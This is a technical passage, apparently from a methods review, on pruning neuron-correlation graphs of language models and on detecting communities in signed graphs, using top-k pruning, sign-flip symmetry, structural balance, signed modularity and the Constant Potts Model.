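| 5 | Both units | 6 | 9 | 0 |

At k = 2 every negative edge disappears. The graph still has the two groups, but no longer shows that they move in opposite directions. The nine correlations of −0.4 are stronger than any of g's, yet the either-unit rule drops them and keeps g's edges at 0.32 and 0.30, because top-k pruning ranks each unit's edges separately. The −0.4 edges rank third for the a and b units, while the 0.32 edge ranks first for g.

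At k = 5 the negative edges between the groups return. The either-unit rule now keeps 20 of the 21 pairs, including two very weak ones, and the both-units rule still isolates g. Keeping the signs in step 3 therefore does not guarantee a graph with negative edges, because a small k will remove most of a layer's negative correlations if its positive ones are mostly stronger. Listing each unit's strongest positive and strongest negative partners separately would avoid this.

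### Top-k pruning always returns edges

Under the either-unit rule, each unit gets at least k edges even if it has no real partners. If all 4,096 units were independent and we had 1,000 samples, the sampling error of each correlation would be 0.032. A unit's 20 strongest correlations are 0.49% of its 4,095 correlations, and 0.49% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.81 standard deviations from the mean. The twentieth-strongest correlation would therefore be about 2.81 × 0.032, or 0.09.

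Lowering k barely helps, since the cutoff is about 0.10 for k = 5 and 0.07 for k = 100. Adding samples works much better, and 10,000 independent samples would lower the cutoff for k = 20 to 0.03. If the 1,000 samples carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the cutoff rises to 0.18.

The both-units rule filters out little noise. When units are independent, they all have nearly the same cutoff, so a correlation strong enough for one unit's list is usually strong enough for the other's. About 87% of list entries are two-sided in this case. The both-units rule would keep about 36,000 meaningless edges, compared with about 46,000 under the either-unit rule.

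Noise edges do less harm when the graph keeps its weights, because an edge of 0.09 has much less influence than one of 0.5. They matter more in a layer where all the correlations are weak, or when researchers set every surviving edge to 1. Reporting the weakest edges in the graph would let readers compare them with the noise cutoff.

### Other ways to prune

A *fixed threshold* keeps every correlation whose absolute value exceeds a set cutoff. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how transformers process rare tokens, builds signed graphs of neurons from 1,000 contexts and keeps correlations above 0.1 in absolute value. With 1,000 independent samples, about one unrelated pair in 640 would pass this threshold, or roughly 13,000 edges in a layer of 4,096 units. A fixed threshold can also leave a unit with no edges. In the seven-unit example, a threshold of 0.35 keeps all the edges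 within and between the two groups but leaves g with none. No threshold gives the same graph as k = 2 with the either-unit rule, because any threshold low enough to keep g's edges also keeps the −0.4 edges.

A *fixed density* keeps a set share of all pairs, starting with the strongest. The threshold then depends on the data, which makes graphs of the same size easier to compare. Masuda and colleagues point out that a network with weaker correlations overall gets more spurious edges, and that its weaker correlations no longer show up as fewer edges. Top-k pruning has both problems. It produces lists of the same length for an untrained model and a trained one, so any difference in correlation strength shows up only in the edge weights.

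Brain researchers have worked with these choices for longer, but *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013), which compares methods that fix the threshold, the average number of edges per node or the density, finds no consensus on which is best. One precaution is to repeat the analysis over a range of thresholds. Masuda and colleagues describe a study that used thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5. It found that, over much of that range, the brain networks of children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder were somewhat less small-world than those of healthy children.

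*Significance filtering* keeps only correlations that are unlikely to arise by chance. When every pair has the same number of samples, this is a fixed threshold with a statistical justification. With 1,000 independent samples, a threshold of about 0.18 would limit the chance of any false edge among 8.4 million pairs to 5%. The method stops pruning once the dataset is large. With 100 million independent samples, a correlation of 0.001 would pass. Masuda and colleagues also describe *adaptive* thresholds, which are higher for pairs whose products of activations vary more. These could help with units that correlate only because of a few extreme samples.

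In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied significance filtering to a different kind of graph. For each of about ten million prompts, they estimated how much each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B influenced the model's next-token prediction, and listed the top five neurons in each layer. They joined two neurons if both were listed for at least five of the same prompts and the number of shared prompts had a z-score of at least 8, given how often each neuron was listed overall.

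The z-score corrects for how often each neuron is listed. Two neurons that are each listed for a tenth of the ten million prompts will coincide on about 100,000 prompts by chance, so even a count that large would not give them an edge. The minimum count keeps rare neurons from being linked by a few coincidences. If two neurons are each listed for 1,000 prompts, the number of coincidences expected by chance is 0.1, and three would give a z-score of about 9. Top-k pruning has no similar correction for units that correlate with almost everything.

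*Backbone methods* are meant to keep the edges that matter most to the graph's structure. One of them, the *maximal spanning tree*, joins all the nodes using the strongest edges that don't form a loop, so a graph of seven units keeps six edges. *Information filtering in complex weighted networks* (2010) objects that this removes every cycle, and cycles are an important feature of real networks. The removed cycles include every triangle, which is a serious loss when the aim is to find tightly linked groups. Signed correlations cause another problem. If we rank the seven-unit correlations from most positive to most negative, the tree joins the b units to the rest through the edge between g and b3, whose correlation of −0.08 is the weakest in the matrix.

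The *disparity filter*, another backbone method, keeps an edge if it carries an unusually large share of the total weight at either of its nodes. In a full graph with n nodes, an edge with share p gets a significance score of (1 − p)^(n−2). A low score means that dividing the weight at random would rarely give that edge so much. With 4,096 units and a 5% significance level, an edge must be about three times as strong as the unit's average edge to be kept. The filter needs positive weights, so we would have to apply it to absolute correlations. It tests each of a unit's 4,095 edges separately, so even if the units were independent, it would keep about 1.7% of pairs, which is more than top-k pruning keeps with k = 20.

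### Network structure from featureless data

Pruned graphs often have features that look like signs of organisation, such as hubs, many triangles and short paths between nodes. Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, showed that these can arise from data with almost no structure. They gave each pair of nodes, i and j, a normally distributed score:

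X(ij) = √(1 − 2ρ) Y(ij) + √ρ (Z(i) + Z(j))

Here Y is random noise for the pair, Z is each node's random tendency to score high or low, and ρ is the correlation between two scores that share a node. A pair gets an edge if its score is above a threshold. The same rules apply to every node, and there are no groups.

The resulting networks had short paths, a few nodes with very many edges (hubs), and up to several orders of magnitude more triangles than a random graph of the same density. Before thresholding, the nodes' total scores follow a normal distribution. The threshold creates the hubs by exaggerating small differences between nodes. If ρ is 0.25 and the threshold keeps 0.1% of pairs, a node whose tendency is two standard deviations above average will have more than 40 times as many edges as an average node. Cantwell and colleagues report similar results for the disparity filter.

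They did not find community structure, so their model can't explain away communities. The proportion of connected triples that form triangles also shrank towards zero in large networks. They warn that the model does not apply directly to correlation matrices, which obey constraints that their scores do not. But Masuda and colleagues cite a result showing that graphs made by thresholding the correlations of independent random data also have high clustering. Hubs and triangles in a pruned correlation graph are therefore weak evidence that a network is organised, and communities need to be compared with chance separately.

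### How much information survives: graph probing

Zheng and colleagues used their single-text graphs to test how much a pruned graph still reveals about a language model. Their method, *graph probing*, uses a simple predictor, or *probe*, to estimate the model's *perplexity* from a graph. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the text. A value of 10 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. They removed the 1% of texts with the highest perplexity and the 1% with the lowest, trained the probe on 80% of the remaining graphs and tested it on the other 20%.

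On the full graphs of the three small models, a linear probe (a learned weighted sum of the correlations) explained 85% to 86% of the variation in perplexity. A probe with a hidden layer of 32 units explained 89% to 91%.

Zheng and colleagues then deleted the weakest edges and trained new probes. Removing up to 90% of the edges made little difference. With 99% removed, the probes still explained more than 60% of the variation. In a model with 768 units per layer, the graph then has about 2,900 edges, or fewer than eight per unit. Pruning made it practical to study models with up to 14 billion parameters, where the probes explained up to 91% of the variation.

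Some of this accuracy may come from text length, which ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Chance correlations are about twice as large in the shortest texts as in the longest, so a graph carries information about its text's length. Models also tend to predict better with more context, so length would help the probe estimate perplexity. Testing the probe on texts of equal length would show whether length contributes to its accuracy.

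Zheng and colleagues also identified hubs, the units with the highest total connection strength. For each of two Qwen2.5 models, they averaged the graphs over the whole dataset and took the top 50 hubs. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in every individual text's graph. They then tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 1% of the units in a middle layer set to zero. Zeroing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest, more than zeroing the units with the highest activations did.

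This is strong evidence that the hub units matter. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that language models use their topological structure, but zeroing a unit removes everything it carries, including anything unrelated to its correlations. The same units may also be permanent hubs simply because the correlations include each text's first token, which has extreme activations. Leaving that token out of the correlations would show how many hubs remain.

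None of these results show that communities survive pruning. The linear probe adds up edges one at a time, without information about whether they form groups, yet it does nearly as well as the more complex probe. Perplexity might depend on a few particular correlations, or on the overall strength of the correlations. Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet examined modularity in their graphs.

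Pruning can also destroy a community while keeping strong and informative edges. Suppose 100 units all correlate with each other at 0.3, and each also correlates at 0.5 with its own 20 units outside the group. Top-k pruning with k = 20 keeps all the outside edges and deletes every edge within the group.

In *Weight Thresholding on Complex Networks*, Yan, Jeub and colleagues (2018) compared communities before and after pruning in networks of brain wiring, world trade, airline routes and scientific co-authorship. Removing most of the edges, starting with the weakest, left the communities largely unchanged. The researchers attribute this to a feature of many real networks, in which the heaviest edges tend to belong to the nodes with the most edges. When they destroyed that relationship, the communities were no longer robust to pruning.

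A full correlation matrix can't have this feature, because every unit starts with the same number of edges. We therefore can't assume that its communities are equally robust. Fernando and Guitchounts compared four ways of detecting communities, but only on graphs with k = 20. Repeating the analysis with k = 10, 50 and 200 would show how much the communities depend on k.

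## What positive and negative edges mean

A positive edge joins two units that tend to be above their averages on the same samples. The units may respond to the same feature, respond to different features that often occur together, or follow a signal that runs through the whole layer. Negative edges also have at least three possible causes, and the correlation alone is not enough to determine which one applies.

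### Three sources of negative edges

Two units can respond in opposite ways to the same feature. If one unit's activation rises as film reviews become more favourable and another's falls by the same amount, they correlate at −1, and both contain the same information.

The units may instead respond to different features that rarely occur together. Gurnee and colleagues found three GPT-2 neurons that respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, respectively. Most passages are probably about at most one of these regions, so these neurons may correlate negatively. Neither unit can replace the other in this case, because when the Canada neuron is inactive, the text could be about Japan or cooking.

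Finally, a negative edge can be an artefact of removing a signal that the units share. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of units, and each activation is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: a signal shared by the whole layer, a signal shared by the unit's group, and the unit's own noise. Units in the same group correlate at 0.67, and units in different groups correlate at 0.33. If we subtract the layer's average from every unit on every sample, these correlations become 0.33 and −0.33. Every edge between the groups is now negative, even though the two groups' signals are independent.

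Brain researchers have argued for years about what negative correlations mean. Many of them use *global signal regression*, which removes from the signal at each point in the brain whatever the brain-wide average predicts. *Altered Topological Properties of Functional Brain Network Associated with Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) reports that Murphy and colleagues proved this forces about half of the correlations to become negative. They concluded that the method most likely produced a well-known opposition between regions active during tasks and regions active at rest. However, the global signal can also reflect neural activity, so removing it may discard some of that activity.

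LayerNorm has a similar effect in transformers because it subtracts the average of the coordinates at every token. If 4,096 coordinates varied independently and equally, the subtraction would lower each correlation by only 0.0002, so the effect matters only when the coordinates share a substantial signal. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, does not subtract the average.

None of these explanations concerns how the units affect the network's output. Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that makes GPT-2's next-token prediction less certain and another that makes it more certain. Their output weights point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.886, but their activations could still correlate positively if both are active on the same tokens.

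### The limit for sparse units

Mutual exclusion produces surprisingly weak correlations when units are rarely active. Take two units that each have activation 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 otherwise, and that are never active together. Each has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The average product of their activations is zero, so their covariance is 0 − p², and their correlation is

r = −p² / [p(1 − p)] = −p/(1 − p)

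| Share of inputs on which each unit is active | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1 |
| 25% | −0.33 |
| 10% | −0.11 |
| 5% | −0.053 |
| 1% | −0.010 |

This is the lowest possible correlation between any two units that are never negative and are each active on a share p of inputs, for p up to 50%. If their activations vary in size when they are active, the lowest possible correlation is even closer to zero. For example, p = 5% gives −0.039 when the nonzero activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

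In contrast, two such on-off units that are always active together correlate at 1, however rare they are. Top-k pruning is therefore more likely to keep edges between units that are active together than edges between units that exclude each other. With k = 20 and 1,000 independent samples, the noise cutoff is about 0.09, so pruning would remove the edge between two perfectly exclusive units that are each active on 5% of inputs. Each unit would have to be active on more than 8.3% of inputs for the edge to survive.

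With only 1,000 inputs, we could hardly detect the exclusion anyway. Two unrelated units that are each active on 5% of inputs will be active together on 2.5 inputs on average, and about 8% of such pairs will never be active together. With 10,000 inputs, the expected overlap is 25 inputs, so a pair that never overlaps is clearly exclusive. But top-k pruning would still drop the edge if each unit had 20 stronger correlations.

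If two ReLU neurons are active equally often and correlate at −0.5, the floor implies that each is active on at least a third of inputs, so they can't be detecting two rare features. Residual-stream coordinates can be positive or negative and are seldom exactly zero, so the floor does not apply to them.

### How exclusive features can share an axis

A network can also respond in opposite ways to features that never occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that compress many features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one experiment, the networks had two dimensions for two pairs of features, and only one feature in each pair could be active at a time. The trained networks represented the two features in each pair as opposite directions, so each pair had an axis that was positive for one feature and negative for the other.

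Two units that respond to this axis with opposite signs will correlate at −1, even if the features correlate at only −0.05. A strong negative edge between residual coordinates can therefore reflect either a single feature or two mutually exclusive ones.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows how easy it is to miss half of such an axis. It examined sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into mostly inactive components. One component matched the directions of two opposite features almost perfectly but was active on every sample with one feature and on none with the other.

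It isn't clear how often large models arrange features this way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. Networks with 6 to 10 dimensions placed features in opposite pairs, those with fewer than 6 reproduced the circle, and those with 12 gave each feature its own direction. In networks trained on which words occur together in Wikipedia text, words with related meanings formed clusters, especially when the networks had few dimensions or training penalised large weights. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that one can't interpret these shapes without knowing the training objective and the data.

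### Three correlations limit one another

The correlations among three units cannot take any values they like. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the units' z-scored activations. We can split z₁ into the part that z₂ predicts and a remainder, and do the same for z₃:

z₁ = r₁₂z₂ + e₁ and z₃ = r₂₃z₂ + e₃

The remainders are uncorrelated with z₂ and have variances 1 − r₁₂² and 1 − r₂₃². The correlation between units 1 and 3 is then r₁₂r₂₃ plus the covariance of the remainders. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so r₁₃ must lie between

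r₁₂r₂₃ − √[(1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)] and r₁₂r₂₃ + √[(1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

If the square root is smaller than the absolute value of r₁₂r₂₃, the whole range is on one side of zero. Squaring both and cancelling r₁₂²r₂₃² turns this condition into

r₁₂² + r₂₃² > 1

When this holds, r₁₃ must have the same sign as the product r₁₂r₂₃.

| r₁₂ | r₂₃ | Sum of squares | Possible values of r₁₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
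| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.13 | −0.99 to −0.13 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.52 | −0.97 to 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.82 to 1 |

A weaker constraint holds even if we discard the signs. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, note that √(1 − r²) obeys the triangle inequality, so it behaves like a distance. If two of the correlations are 0.9 in absolute value, the third must be at least 0.49 in absolute value.

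### Structural balance

*Structural balance* comes from the study of social networks, in which positive edges represent friendship and negative edges represent hostility. A triangle is balanced if the product of its three signs is positive, so it has either zero or two negative edges. "The enemy of my enemy is my friend" describes a balanced triangle with two negative edges. If every pair of nodes has an edge and every triangle is balanced, the nodes form at most two camps, with positive edges inside each camp and negative edges between them. A weaker version also accepts triangles with three negative edges, which allows more than two camps.

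Strong correlations produce balance automatically. If two edges of a triangle are both above 0.71 in absolute value, their squares add up to more than 1, so the third correlation must have the sign that balances the triangle.

The edges of an unbalanced triangle also have a maximum total strength of 1.5, compared with 3 for a balanced triangle. The variance of z₁ + z₂ + z₃ is 3 + 2(r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃). A variance cannot be negative, so the three correlations cannot add up to less than −1.5, which limits three negative edges to a total strength of 1.5. The same limit applies to a triangle with one negative edge, because multiplying the activations of the unit opposite that edge by −1 makes all three edges negative.

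Balance also depends on how many directions the activations vary in. If they vary in only one direction, every triangle is balanced. If they vary equally in two directions and the units are oriented at random, 75% of triangles are balanced. The share approaches 50% as the number of directions grows. A layer whose activations vary mostly in a few directions will therefore have a larger share of balanced triangles than a graph with random signs, even if training has created no opposing groups.

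Top-k pruning keeps the strongest correlations, where these constraints matter most, so two opposing groups in a pruned graph are weaker evidence of organisation than they appear. In the seven-unit example, however, all the triangles are balanced even though the correlations of 0.6 and −0.4 are too weak to force this.

Real data can be unbalanced. Di Vece, Agrimi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing imbalance in signed brain networks*, analysed resting brain scans of 100 people, with each brain divided into 116 regions, and found some imbalance under both the strict and the weak definition. Triangles with three negative edges were especially common among regions below the cortex.

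### The sign-flip test

Multiplying a unit's activations by −1 loses no information, since multiplying by −1 again restores them. But it reverses the sign of all the unit's edges, which can move the unit to another community.

In the seven-unit example, flipping a1 changes its correlations to −0.6 with a2 and a3, 0.4 with the three b units, and −0.32 with g. Its only positive edges are now with the b units, so a method that groups units by positive edges and separates them by negative ones would put a1 with the b units. If we flip all three b units instead, every edge becomes positive. The groups no longer appear opposed, although edges within them are still stronger than edges between them.

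Whether this matters depends on whether the network itself fixes the sign. We can test this by checking whether the network's output stays the same when we flip the unit's sign and adjust the weights around it.

| Type of unit | Can its sign flip on its own? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU neuron | No | Positive and negative inputs have different effects |
| Tanh neuron | Yes | tanh(−x) = −tanh(x) |
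| Gated neuron | Yes | One of its two inputs enters only by multiplication |
| Residual coordinate with RMSNorm | Yes | The vector's length does not depend on signs |
| Residual coordinate with LayerNorm | Only if all flip together | Flipping one changes the average |

Gated neurons are common in current language models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the activation of one common type, SwiGLU, as Swish(x_gate) × x_in, where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Flipping the sign of the weights that produce x_in flips the sign of the activation, and flipping the sign of the output weights as well leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, and Gemma models use a close variant that allows the same flip.

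Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved the results for residual coordinates and tested them numerically. Randomly reordering and flipping the coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B, with matching changes to the weights, altered its outputs by less than 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping coordinates independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered its outputs by more than 100. Moving LayerNorm's subtraction into the neighbouring weights, as Ashkboos and colleagues do, would make it possible to flip GPT-2's coordinates individually without this change in outputs. An unmodified LayerNorm model still allows all the coordinates to be flipped together, but this has no effect on the correlations, so its signed graph does not have this ambiguity.

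Training does not determine the signs in an RMSNorm model either. The random starting weights are usually as likely to be negative as positive, and Sweeney shows that AdamW, a common version of the Adam training algorithm, treats a flipped coordinate the same way. Every training run therefore has an equally likely counterpart that produces the same model with any chosen coordinates flipped. As a result, the sign of a correlation between two residual coordinates is effectively random, even when its size is meaningful. If 40 coordinates all responded strongly to one feature, about 20 would rise with it and 20 would fall, and a signed method would tend to split them into two communities.

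This is a serious problem for interpreting the signed communities that Fernando and Guitchounts found in residual streams. Top-k pruning by absolute correlation selects the same pairs of units after a sign flip, but the division into communities can change. One can check for this by flipping the signs of a random half of the units, running the algorithm again and comparing the communities.

Sweeney's experiments show that ignoring this ambiguity can cause true matches to be missed. He reordered and sign-flipped the coordinates of several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then used correlation to match each coordinate to its original. He recovered about 50% of the matches by choosing the most positive correlation and 100% by choosing the largest absolute correlation.

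Signs are more useful for comparing versions of one model, because further training mostly preserves them. When Sweeney compared models with their further-trained versions, between 96.2% and 100% of coordinates still matched themselves, generally with the same sign.

### Keeping or discarding signs

Researchers can keep the signs, take absolute values, square the correlations, or drop the negative correlations. Most studies of artificial networks have discarded the signs in some way. Horta and colleagues dropped the negative correlations, and Hod and colleagues squared all the correlations. Lange and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Songdechakraiwut and Wu, and Ballester and colleagues took absolute values.

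Two more recent studies also use absolute values. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) tracks changes in the correlation graph to decide when to stop training, and *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (He and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) uses similar changes to set the size of training steps. Both methods only need to measure how much the graph changes, so the signs may not matter much for them.

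The absolute value and the square of a correlation stay the same when a unit's sign flips, so they are safer for units whose signs are arbitrary. Squaring also reduces the influence of weak correlations. In the earlier example of a unit with 20 related units and 4,075 unrelated ones, the noise totals about 17 times the real correlations in absolute value, but only about 2.3 times after squaring.

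The drawback is that opposing groups can merge. In the four-photograph example, every correlation among the two animal units and the two vehicle units is at least 0.82 in absolute value, so all four would form one community. That would be reasonable if the units were residual coordinates measuring a single contrast between animals and vehicles, but misleading if they were ReLU neurons, two detecting animals and two detecting vehicles.

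The case for keeping the signs of correlations is stronger in biology. In *Uncovering functional signature in neural systems via random matrix theory*, Almog, Buijink and colleagues (2019) argue that brain modules both support and oppose one another, so discarding negative correlations can hide part of the structure. Their method removes random noise and any signal shared by the whole system, then looks for groups that are positively correlated internally and negatively correlated with each other. They applied it to gene activity in neurons from the biological clock of mice and found two negatively correlated groups that other methods had missed. The groups' relative size and the strength of their interaction depended on the day length the mice had been exposed to.

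Removing the shared signal can itself create negative correlations, so the two groups may oppose each other only relative to the rhythm of the whole clock. The link with day length is better evidence that the groups are biologically meaningful.

Di Vece and colleagues show how much the signs can depend on the baseline. They avoided global signal regression because critics say it artificially balances the numbers of positive and negative signs. Instead, they recorded whether each region was above or below its own average at each moment, and counted how often each pair of regions was both above or both below.

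| Baseline for agreement | Positive edges (share of pairs) | Negative edges (share of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| More agreement than disagreement | 93% | 7% |
| Random data with the same overall share of high values | 75% | 1% |
| Random data that also matches each region and each moment | 22% | 32% |

The strictest baseline accounts for moments when most of the brain is active together, so using it resembles removing a global signal. Many of its negative edges join regions whose activity agrees more than half the time, but less often than the baseline predicts. With the two simpler baselines, negative edges were less consistent across people than positive ones.

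Even so, the sign of a brain region's signal has a physical meaning, because a rise in blood oxygen differs from a fall. The biological argument for keeping signs therefore applies fairly well to ReLU neurons, whose signs are fixed by the network. It gives little support for keeping them in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where the signs of half the coordinates could be flipped, with the weights adjusted to match, without changing the model's output.

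## Finding communities in a signed graph

A *partition* of a graph assigns each unit to exactly one community. To find a good partition, we need a score that ranks partitions and an algorithm that searches for one with a high score. A computer can check all 877 possible partitions of seven units, but a layer with thousands of units has far too many to check.

### Why ordinary modularity fails

Modularity, the best-known score, compares the weight inside communities with the weight we would expect by chance:

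Q = (1/2m) Σ [w(ij) − k(i)k(j)/2m]

The sum covers every pair of units i and j in the same community. w(ij) is the weight of the edge between them, k(i) is the *strength* of unit i (the total weight of its edges), and 2m is the sum of all the strengths. The term k(i)k(j)/2m is the expected weight between i and j if we rewired the graph at random without changing any unit's strength. If two units have strengths of 4 and 5 and 2m is 100, the expected weight is 0.2, so putting them in the same community raises Q only if their edge weighs more than 0.2.

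Gómez, Jensen and Arenas (2008), in *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data*, explain why this formula fails when some weights are negative. The formula uses k(i)/2m as the probability that a random edge attaches to unit i, but with negative weights this value can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Positive and negative edges can also cancel, so a unit with many strong edges may have a strength of zero.

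*Partitioning signed networks* (Traag, Doreian and Mrvar, 2018) gives an example with two groups, one of five nodes and one of two. Every edge within a group has weight 1 and every edge between the groups has weight −1. Each node in the larger group has a strength of 4 − 2 = 2, each node in the smaller group has a strength of 1 − 5 = −4, and 2m is 2.

| Pair of nodes | Actual weight | Expected weight | Difference |
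|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the larger group | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Both in the smaller group | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| One in each group | −1 | −4 | 3 |

The formula therefore gives a higher score when nodes connected by negative edges are grouped together and nodes connected by positive edges are separated. Summed over all pairs, it gives −17 for the correct partition and 13 for a single community of all seven nodes.

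Perfectly correlated data cause a different failure. Suppose all the units in one group have identical activations and all the units in another have the same activations with the sign reversed, so every correlation is 1 or −1. Gómez and colleagues show that if we include each unit's correlation with itself, the expected weight equals the actual weight for every pair, so every partition scores zero. If the two groups are the same size, all the strengths are zero and the score is undefined.

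Sometimes the formula still gives the right groups the highest score. In the seven-unit graph with k = 5 and the either-unit rule, the highest-scoring grouping puts g with the a units and leaves the b units on their own. But its score is 5.24, and modularity can't exceed 1 when all the weights are positive.

### Signed modularity

The solution is to calculate expected weights separately for the positive and negative subgraphs. Gómez and colleagues define signed modularity as

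Q = [1/(2m⁺ + 2m⁻)] Σ [w(ij) − k⁺(i)k⁺(j)/2m⁺ + k⁻(i)k⁻(j)/2m⁻]

where k⁺ and m⁺ come from the positive edges, and k⁻ and m⁻ come from the absolute weights of the negative edges. A partition scores well if its communities have more positive weight and less negative weight inside them than we would expect by chance. In the example with five and two nodes, a pair in the larger group now contributes 0.47, a pair in the smaller group contributes 2.20, and a pair with one node in each contributes −0.68 (before dividing by the total weight), so the correct partition wins.

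Traag and Bruggeman (2008), in *Community detection in networks with positive and negative links*, generalize Gómez and colleagues' formula by multiplying the expected positive weight by a parameter γ⁺ and the expected negative weight by γ⁻. Raising γ⁺ generally produces smaller communities, and raising γ⁻ generally produces larger ones. When both equal 1, the two formulas are the same.

Gómez and colleagues tested their version on 97 types of shop in Lyon, with positive edges between types that tend to be near each other and negative edges between types that tend to be apart. They compared the communities with the Chamber of Commerce's classification. Signed modularity scored 0.23 and ordinary modularity scored 0.15 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. The improvement is modest, and a commercial classification may not be the right standard for how shops cluster in space.

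Their formula weights the positive and negative parts by each part's share of the total edge weight. If 90% of the weight is negative, the positive part counts for 0.1 and the negative part for 0.9. In *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework*, a review for brain researchers, Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues (2021) note that treating the signs equally may be acceptable when the amounts of positive and negative weight are similar but is more of a problem when they are not.

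Rubinov and Sporns argued in 2011 that positive edges should count for more. A positive edge is direct evidence that two nodes belong together, whereas a negative edge suggests only that they belong apart, not where each should go. Seven units can be partitioned in 877 ways. A given pair is together in 203 of these and apart in 674, so learning that two units belong together rules out far more partitions than learning that they belong apart. Rubinov and Sporns's version always gives the positive part a weight of 1 and weights the negative part by its share, which would be 0.9 in this example.

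### The Constant Potts Model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed a simpler score, the *Constant Potts Model* (CPM). It replaces the expected weight of each pair with a constant, the *resolution parameter* γ. In a signed graph, a community of n units scores

P − N − γ × n(n − 1)/2

where P is the total positive weight inside the community, N is the total absolute negative weight inside it, and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of members. The score of a partition is the sum over its communities. A unit on its own scores zero.

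Fernando and Guitchounts use this score with γ = 0.001. They treat the positive and negative subgraphs as two layers with the same communities. The positive layer has a resolution of 0.001 and a weight of 1, and the negative layer has a resolution of 0 and a weight of −1. In leidenalg, the software they used, the total score is the sum of each layer's score multiplied by its weight, according to the *Multiplex* documentation. The positive layer contributes P minus 0.001 for each pair, and the negative layer subtracts N. If the negative layer's resolution were above zero, the total score would also increase for every pair of members in a community, whether or not they had an edge.

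Traag, Doreian and Mrvar show that only the difference between the two resolutions matters. Resolutions of 0.101 and 0.1 would give the same communities as 0.001 and 0, and so would running CPM directly on the signed weights with γ = 0.001. Unlike modularity, CPM therefore needs no correction for negative edges.

We can now work out when two communities should merge. Suppose they have r and s members and the net weight between them (positive minus absolute negative) is W. Merging adds W to the score. It also adds rs pairs, one for each way of choosing a member from each community, which costs γrs. The communities should merge if

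W > γrs

Two communities should merge only if the average net weight per pair between them exceeds γ, and the reverse rule applies to splitting a community. A single unit should join a community of s members if its net weight to them exceeds γs. In the best partition, the average net weight between any two communities is therefore at most γ, and the average between any two parts that a community could be split into is at least γ.

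When γ = 0, CPM measures structural balance, so the best partition has the smallest total of negative weight inside communities and positive weight between them. This can produce very large communities, because even a weak positive link will merge two groups with no negative edges between them. Traag, Doreian and Mrvar found this in a network of alliances and conflicts between countries in 2010. With γ = 0, one community covered most of the world outside Africa. With γ = 0.1, the Americas, Europe and the former Soviet Union were separate communities, and Africa split into several blocs.

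### The resolution limit

Modularity can miss small communities in a large graph. This problem, called the *resolution limit*, follows from modularity's rule for merging communities. According to leidenalg's documentation, modularity is the same as CPM if each node's size is set to its strength and γ to 1/2m. Two communities should therefore merge if the weight between them exceeds K(r)K(s)/2m, where K is the total strength of a community's members. Adding nodes elsewhere in the graph increases 2m, which lowers this threshold even if the new nodes have no connection to either community.

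The standard example is a ring of *cliques*, groups in which every node has an edge to every other. Suppose each clique has five nodes and a single edge to the next clique on each side, and all edges have weight 1. Each clique has a total strength of 5 × 4 + 2 = 22. With q cliques, 2m is 22q, and the expected weight between two neighbouring cliques is 22²/(22q) = 22/q. The actual weight is 1, so merging neighbours increases modularity once the ring has more than 22 cliques, even though each clique is fully connected.

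Under CPM, merging two of these cliques adds 1 to the score and subtracts 25γ from it. CPM therefore merges them if γ is below 0.04 and keeps them separate if it is above, however long the ring is.

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov use this property to define when a score is free of the resolution limit. If we keep some communities from a graph's best partition and delete all the other nodes, those communities must still be the best partition of the remaining graph. CPM meets this condition because each pair's contribution depends only on its own weight and γ, but modularity does not, because there the contribution also depends on the rest of the graph.

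But CPM can't find communities of every size and density at once. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (2008), Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues studied an earlier family of scores that includes modularity with a resolution parameter. They concluded that no known principle determines the right value of this parameter, and that a single global score probably can't detect all the communities if their sizes vary widely. We still have to choose γ in CPM, although it is easier to interpret there.

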